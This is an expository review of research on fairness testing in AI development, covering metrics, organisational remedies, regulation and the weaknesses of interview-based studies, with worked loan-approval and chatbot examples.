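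Two of the experts suggested quick ways to check whether a measure is worth using. One asked teams to write down, in plain English, what a rise or fall in the measure would mean for someone affected by the system, and also asked what could change the measure without advancing the team's goal. The other compared the results with what the team already knew about its data.

In the loan example, the bank approves 55% of applicants in group A and 37% (74 of 200) in group B. Suppose a stern warning on the website discourages 50 people in group B from applying, all of whom the model would have refused. The approval rate in group B rises to 49% (74 of 150) and the gap shrinks from 18 points to about six, even though no more people in group B get loans. A team that asks what else could change the gap might notice this before it reports an improvement.

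Some experts also wanted people outside the company to help decide what is good enough. Two proposed panels of ordinary citizens, who would hear from specialists and then choose between measures or set a threshold. OpenAI and Meta have paid for panels on other questions. A panel could make the choice more legitimate than if the lending department decided alone, but Smith warns that companies tend to offer panels a narrow set of options. Citizens might choose between a five-point and a ten-point gap but have no say in whether the bank should use the model at all.

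### Which remedies teams use

Practitioners and researchers have proposed several ways to make fairness checks a normal part of development. Teams already use some of them, while others are mainly recommendations.

| Remedy | Evidence of use | Sign that it has become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Planning templates | One manager interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues | Every meeting records "no fairness issues", with no test result |
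| Model cards | The same manager, and companies in several studies that Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed | The card shows results for an older version of the model |
| Checklists | Teams in the reviewed studies, especially recent ones | People tick every item on the day before release |
| Release criteria | Some leading companies in the reviewed studies | Managers make an exception whenever a product fails |
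| Automated tests on each build | De Souza Santos and colleagues recommend them but do not report their use | Engineers rerun a failed test until it passes |

One manager used planning templates that included fairness in the agenda for a sprint, a short work period that often lasts two weeks. His team discussed fairness when choosing tasks and again when reviewing the finished work, and tracked its fairness requirements in Jira. These discussions take a few minutes per meeting and bring up problems while the team can still change its plans.

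The same manager, however, said that fairness lost its priority unless someone made it a product requirement. His team had the most elaborate procedure that Boufaied and colleagues describe, but other demands still took priority over fairness. A template can remind people to discuss a problem, but they also need time to fix it. A better template would require a task, an owner and a test result.

Model cards are short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works. One manager's cards reported results by gender, age and region, so colleagues who hadn't run the tests could see gaps between groups. Model cards are most useful when someone must read them before making a decision. If a bank retrains its loan model every month, it also has to update the card's results each time, because the gaps may have changed.

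Fairness checklists began as a research proposal, and teams now adapt them. Deng, Balayn and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Madaio and others as evidence that practitioners rarely used the checklists in their daily work at the time. In a 2024 study with Madaio as lead author, data scientists and product managers rewrote checklist items to suit their products and added them to their existing tools. Rewriting makes vague items usable, but it also lets a team remove an item that would have caused trouble, so someone outside the team should see the changes.

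A checklist question such as "Have you considered fairness?" makes box-ticking easy because anyone can say yes. Teams would have to run a test to answer a question such as "What was the largest gap between groups, and how many people were in the smallest group?"

Release criteria go further because they can stop a product from being released. Deng, Balayn and colleagues report that leading companies increasingly require AI systems to meet risk thresholds before release, sometimes with a committee to oversee them. These thresholds cover responsible AI generally, so a company may have one for privacy and none for fairness, as the practice of the experts in Smith's study suggests. Exceptions are sometimes necessary, for example when a new model misses the threshold but is still fairer than the one it replaces. The company should record who approved each exception and when it expires, because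 unlimited exceptions would make the criterion optional.

### Automated tests on every build

De Souza Santos and colleagues recommend adding fairness tests to continuous integration, in which software automatically rebuilds and tests a program whenever someone changes it. Many teams already use this method to catch ordinary bugs. Fairness tests run this way would not depend on a volunteer remembering them, and they would show which change had caused a problem. Some of the fairness specialists in earlier studies have pipelines they can rerun when asked, but not every change has to pass them.

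The loan model is relatively easy to test automatically. Each new version could process the same 1,000 applications, and the build would fail if the gap among qualified applicants exceeded the bank's limit. The team would still need fresh data for a final check.

A chatbot is harder to test because its answers vary. Suppose its true refusal rate is 6% for each of two groups. On every build, the bank asks it 100 questions for each group and fails the build if the measured refusal rates differ by five percentage points or more. If each refusal is independent, about 18% of builds will fail by chance, and engineers will soon stop taking the test seriously.

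A team may start rerunning failed tests until one passes. This would hide real faults too. If a fault makes the test fail 60% of the time, a team that allows three attempts has a 78% chance of at least one pass. The bank could instead ask more questions, run the full test overnight, and combine results from several nights before deciding. It should also set the number of attempts before anyone sees the first result.

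Automated checks work best for faults the team already understands and can measure. They won't detect a chatbot's patronising tone unless someone has first noticed the problem and found a way to score it.

There is much better evidence that companies have adopted these remedies than that the remedies work. Of the 161 studies that Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show that a team uses a checklist, but not whether the checklist helps the team find more fairness bugs. On present evidence, the strongest argument for release criteria is that ignoring them has consequences, whereas templates, cards and checklists only inform people.

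### Pressure from clients and the law

Many teams neglect fairness because nobody demands it, so demands from outside should help. Deng, Balayn and colleagues found that some teams invested more in responsible AI once customers showed concrete interest, though their examples concern explainability. A bank that asks its software suppliers for approval rates by group might have a similar effect on fairness. But the people at risk, such as the applicants a bank refuses, are often not the supplier's customers.

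Law can give those people some protection even if no customer asks for it. Practitioners in the reviewed studies often cited legal risk to win managers' support, especially in companies that already had legal and compliance departments. They could then present fairness tests as a condition of doing business. Companies sometimes wrote policies, hired staff and set aside money before a new law took effect.

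Laws may shift practitioners' priorities. In all four surveys in the review that compared practitioners' concerns, privacy ranked first, which the reviewers link to existing privacy laws. The ranking of fairness varied between surveys. These results don't prove that legislation caused the difference, but they match what practitioners said in interviews.

*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a dissertation based on interviews with nine AI practitioners, found that several wanted more regulation, even though they would have to follow the rules themselves. They wanted common standards such as those in the European Union's AI Act. They said they had to defend fairness against deadlines, budgets and performance targets, and that good intentions weakened as a project went on. Nine people are too few to show how common support for regulation is among practitioners.

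Many of the reviewed studies treat the AI Act as a future law, but parts of it now apply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. These powers cover the company that supplies the model behind a bank's chatbot, for example, but do not by themselves make the bank test its own loan model. Legal pressure can also ease, as it has for American lenders.

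A legal duty can produce paperwork instead of fairer systems. In their review, Deng, Balayn and colleagues cite Edelman's finding that American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by creating human resources procedures, which courts could accept as evidence of good faith even when the employers' practices had not changed. They see signs that responsible AI committees and assessments may also come to serve as evidence of good faith without changing companies' practices.

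They suggest that regulators put less weight on long reports and more on decisions. Companies would have to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. The bank then could not satisfy an inspector just by completing an assessment of its loan model. It would have to explain why it kept a model with an 18-point gap when giving up one point of accuracy would have reduced the gap to six points.

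## How far the interview accounts can be trusted

Interviews can establish that a practice exists. If an engineer describes sending a chatbot the same query about Christians and about Muslims, at least one team has probably tested that way. Interviewees can also explain their reasons, which a researcher would have to guess from the code alone.

Interview accounts are weak evidence of how common a practice is, because researchers rarely choose interviewees at random. Even a random sample of the usual size would leave a lot of doubt. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 16 of whom left fairness out when it competed with performance, usability or deadlines. If those 26 were a random sample of practitioners, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of all practitioners who do this would run from 43% to 78%.

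Interviews are even weaker evidence that a practice works. An engineer may be pleased with a newly balanced dataset without having compared the model's decisions before and after balancing it.

### Several papers about the same four projects

The 22 people in the fairness-testing study by de Souza Santos and colleagues worked on four projects in one company. Colleagues on a project share a client, a dataset and a deadline, so their accounts are not 22 independent observations. If one project in ten used a fairness toolkit, there would be a 6% chance that none of 26 randomly chosen projects used one, but a 66% chance with only four projects. The finding that these practitioners seldom used such tools is therefore weak evidence about other companies.

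The same four projects appear in at least four other papers by overlapping groups of researchers. *Responsible AI in the Software Industry* (de Morais Leça, Bento and de Souza Santos, 2024) reports on 25 professionals questioned between 1 June and 5 July 2024, the same dates as in the fairness-testing study. The other papers are about team diversity, fairness debt (the lasting effects of leaving unfairness uncorrected) and signs of bias.

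The fairness-testing paper does not say that its participants appear in other studies, but the interview counts are strong evidence that they do. It describes three rounds of interviews with seven, seven and eight people. De Morais Leça and colleagues describe rounds of seven, seven and 11, and say that three people answered a written questionnaire instead of being interviewed. Those three may account for the difference between the totals of 22 and 25. The participant details in the diversity study by de Souza Santos and colleagues also mostly fit this explanation.

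| | Fairness-testing study | Diversity study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 25 |
| Men, women, non-binary people | 14, 7, 1 | 16, 8, 1 |
| Data scientists, designers, researchers | 9, 4, 1 | 10, 5, 2 |
| Testers, programmers, managers | 4, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 1 |
| People with a PhD | 1 | 5 |
| Length of interviews | 15 to 25 minutes | 23 to 42 minutes |

Adding three people to the first group would account for the second group's gender and job numbers, but not for its four additional PhDs. The interview lengths may differ because those reported in the fairness-testing study cover only the part of each conversation about testing.

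The fairness-testing paper also seems to mix the two totals, 22 and 25 interviewees. Its table lists eight people who are not men, which is 36% of 22, but the text gives 32%, which is eight out of 25. Five other percentages in the same passage fit a total of 25 but not 22, and the conference's abstract gives 25 interviewees.

The recorded time is also puzzling. The diversity and responsible AI papers both report 4 hours and 49 minutes of audio from interviews that lasted at least 23 minutes each, which is enough time for at most 12 interviews. Perhaps the researchers recorded only some of the conversations.

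The quotations may still be accurate, but agreement among these papers adds little evidence. The trial of the test-planning chatbot Bita may not be independent of them either, because its two example products, a sign-language translator and a "smart lipstick", match two of the four projects.

*Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, which describes the same company and projects, relies mainly on interviews but also draws on project documents and observation of internal communication channels. In the fairness-testing study, the researchers say they checked interview statements against the test plans and internal documents they collected, but the evidence in their tables of findings consists entirely of quotations. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a test plan ever contradicted what someone had said.

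### Letting a language model find the quotations

In the fairness-testing study, de Souza Santos and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for the first stage of coding, which involves marking and labelling relevant passages. The researchers then worked in pairs to sort the passages into themes. They compared a random 20% of the extracted quotations with the original transcripts.

This check can reveal quotations that the model invented or altered, but not relevant passages that it missed. Suppose the transcripts contain 130 relevant passages and the model extracts 100 of them correctly. If the researchers check 20 of those 100 and find no mistakes, they still won't know that the model missed 30. To find such omissions, someone would have to read several whole transcripts without seeing the model's selection and then compare the results.

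In their published prompt, the researchers told the model to identify "everything" that professionals considered important to test and to extract as many relevant quotations as possible. That reduces the risk of missing something, but it also makes the model more likely to include ordinary quality checks. This may be one reason the study counts testing a model on unseen data as fairness testing, even when nobody compared groups.

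### Small teams and many researchers

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed people from far more organisations. They recruited five personal contacts and advertised on LinkedIn, where about 102 people expressed interest. Around 40% of those later declined or stopped replying. Ronnie de Souza Santos co-wrote both this study and the fairness-testing study, but the two teams recruited separately, so their agreement is more informative than agreement among papers about the same four projects.

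Twelve of the 26 participants had research titles, such as AI researcher, research fellow or professor. The study included only people with practical experience of AI projects, but someone building a research prototype may have no customers who could be treated unfairly and no release date to meet. Because most participants worked in small teams, the study also provides little evidence about large companies with specialist fairness staff, as its authors acknowledge.

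Explaining fairness during the interviews let participants answer the later questions, but it also influenced their answers. After some guidance, the participant who had never heard of fairness said that sensitive attributes should not affect a model's decisions, which is close to the definition the interviewers used. His answer shows that he could follow the idea, but not that he would have applied it at work.

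Interviewers often stop at saturation, the point when new interviews no longer produce new ideas. In this study, the last of the 26 people interviewed raised a new challenge, the use of AI-generated images, so the list of challenges is probably incomplete.

Some of the study's counts conflict. To explain when saturation occurred, the paper says that the last 14 participants all reported having no techniques for promoting fairness, but its results table puts only 11 people in that category, including at least one earlier participant.

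The researchers found no meaningful differences between roles, levels of experience or regions, and concluded that poor fairness practices are an industry-wide problem. A sample of 26 people cannot establish that, and the results even hint at a difference by experience. Only three participants used explicit fairness measures, and two of them were among the three people with six to nine years' experience. This could easily be a coincidence, but it does not support the claim that experience makes no difference.

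### How the questions shaped the answers

Boufaied and colleagues published their questions, so readers can see how the wording may have affected the answers. Three questions were about obstacles to fairness, and time seems important in only one.

| What the interviewers asked about | Most common kind of answer | Where time came up |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations or challenges in identifying or applying fairness | Problems with data (12 of 26) | One person named lack of time |
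| Challenges in validating fairness requirements | Problems with data (10 of 26) | None of the reported categories concerns time |
| Trade-offs between fairness and other goals | Fairness left out of the decision (16 of 26) | The question itself mentioned "delivery deadlines" |

The first two rows alone might suggest that companies need better data much more than they need time. The third row suggests that many teams would not use better data for fairness tests, because other goals come first. But the question behind that row also covered performance and usability, and its wording implied that fairness competes with them. Participants therefore probably mentioned conflicts they would not have raised unprompted, and some may have overstated small ones.

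Interviewers could ask a neutral question by having people describe their team's last model release, then noting whether fairness or deadlines came up. Holstein and colleagues did something similar in 2019 by asking for specific episodes. Engineers find it harder to answer with a general opinion when asked about a particular event.

The interview questions in the fairness-testing study presupposed that the teams tested for fairness. One was "Who is responsible for testing bias in your project?" and another asked for the testing process step by step. A participant whose team had no such process would have had to correct the interviewer. At least one did so, according to de Morais Leça and colleagues, who quote a participant as saying "we never had this stage of trying to identify" bias. The participant said the team relied on its general assessment of how the model behaved. The fairness-testing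 paper does not quote this remark.

When practitioners don't mention a topic, it is also hard to tell whether they ignore it in their work. De Morais Leça and colleagues found no direct references to privacy or security, but the interviewers had not asked about responsible AI principles by name. A company that films people to build a sign-language dataset probably has to consider their privacy.

### What 161 studies add

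The 2026 review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues covers far more than one company. The researchers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science databases and other collections, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies involving industry practitioners. They read all 161 papers without using generative AI. Two researchers recorded each paper's methods and findings, and the whole team discussed the themes.

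The review describes progress since 2019: practitioners know more about responsible AI, companies have created jobs and routines for it, teams use more tools and guidelines, and more teams consult users and outside experts. It also finds lack of expertise and low priority to be common obstacles still. Over 100 studies describe tools or guidelines as too abstract for daily development.

Newer AI products can be harder to audit for bias because one organisation supplies the model and another builds the application. A company that wants to audit its service may therefore need sensitive data that another company holds.

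Findings that recur in so many studies are unlikely to come from one badly worded question. But one set of interviews can produce several papers, so a count of papers can overstate the amount of independent evidence. All the review's authors have published studies that met its criteria, so they were partly reviewing their own work. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI products and created Fairlearn.

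Most of the evidence for progress comes from comparing different people at different times. A study from 2019 may have included many ordinary developers, and one from 2025 mainly fairness specialists, so apparent progress may partly reflect who was interviewed. Vaast, whose study the review cites, avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. This is better evidence that attitudes changed, but it does not show that the practitioners' systems became fairer.

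The studies concentrate on the United States, but the review gives conflicting figures for the share of papers that included American participants: about 80% (130 of 161) in one passage and 38% in another. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. This matters because concerns can differ between countries. In one study the review cites, American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of machine learning, so they may not describe how teams test chatbots.

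Interviews were the main method, with an average of 27 participants. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and ask them about it. An interviewee might say that the team investigates every failed fairness test, while an observer might see engineers rerun the test until it passes. The review calls for more long-term observation but notes that companies are reluctant to give researchers access. Controlled experiments, which could show whether a practice works, were even rarer, with only two.

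### Where other evidence agrees and where it conflicts

Surveys reach more people than interviews, though they also depend on what people choose to report. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Engineering* (Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 117 practitioners. Boufaied and colleagues cite it as consistent with their finding that fairness often comes second to a project's main goals. Deng, Balayn and colleagues describe a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, which likewise found that organisations struggled to put responsible AI guidelines into practice. Managers and engineers have different reasons to complain, so their agreement on this point makes it somewhat more credible.

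In a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, which the review also cites, AI practitioners were more likely than the general public to put fairness ahead of performance. This does not necessarily contradict the accounts of the 16 interviewees who left fairness out of such decisions, because the survey measured what people valued, while the interviewers asked what teams did. An engineer can sincerely believe that fairness matters more than accuracy and still release an unfair model because the client asked only for accuracy. A company that surveys its staff about their values could easily take their support for fairness as evidence that they test for it.

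Evidence about toolkits is harder to reconcile. The review reports that practitioners have increasingly used them since 2023, but Cannavale and colleagues searched GitHub and found only 20 distinct public projects that applied them to a practical task. These findings could both be correct if companies are using toolkits in private code. But the review relies partly on studies of people who already knew about toolkits or specialised in fairness, and those studies cannot show how many ordinary teams use one. A company could find out whether its own teams use toolkits by searching its code and checking when someone last ran the fairness measurements.

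The review also found that documentation was becoming more common inside companies, while Reuel and colleagues found that many public reports on new models contained little or no information about bias. A developer may keep detailed test results unpublished, or it may write many documents that contain no bias results. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the internal records, and interviewees may not know what their employer left out of the public report.

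The clearest conflict is between practitioners' praise for diverse teams and the results of the programming experiment by Cowgill and colleagues. Researchers could test directly whether diverse teams notice bias earlier by giving diverse and uniform teams the same product with known fairness bugs, asking them to plan and run the tests, and counting the bugs each team finds.
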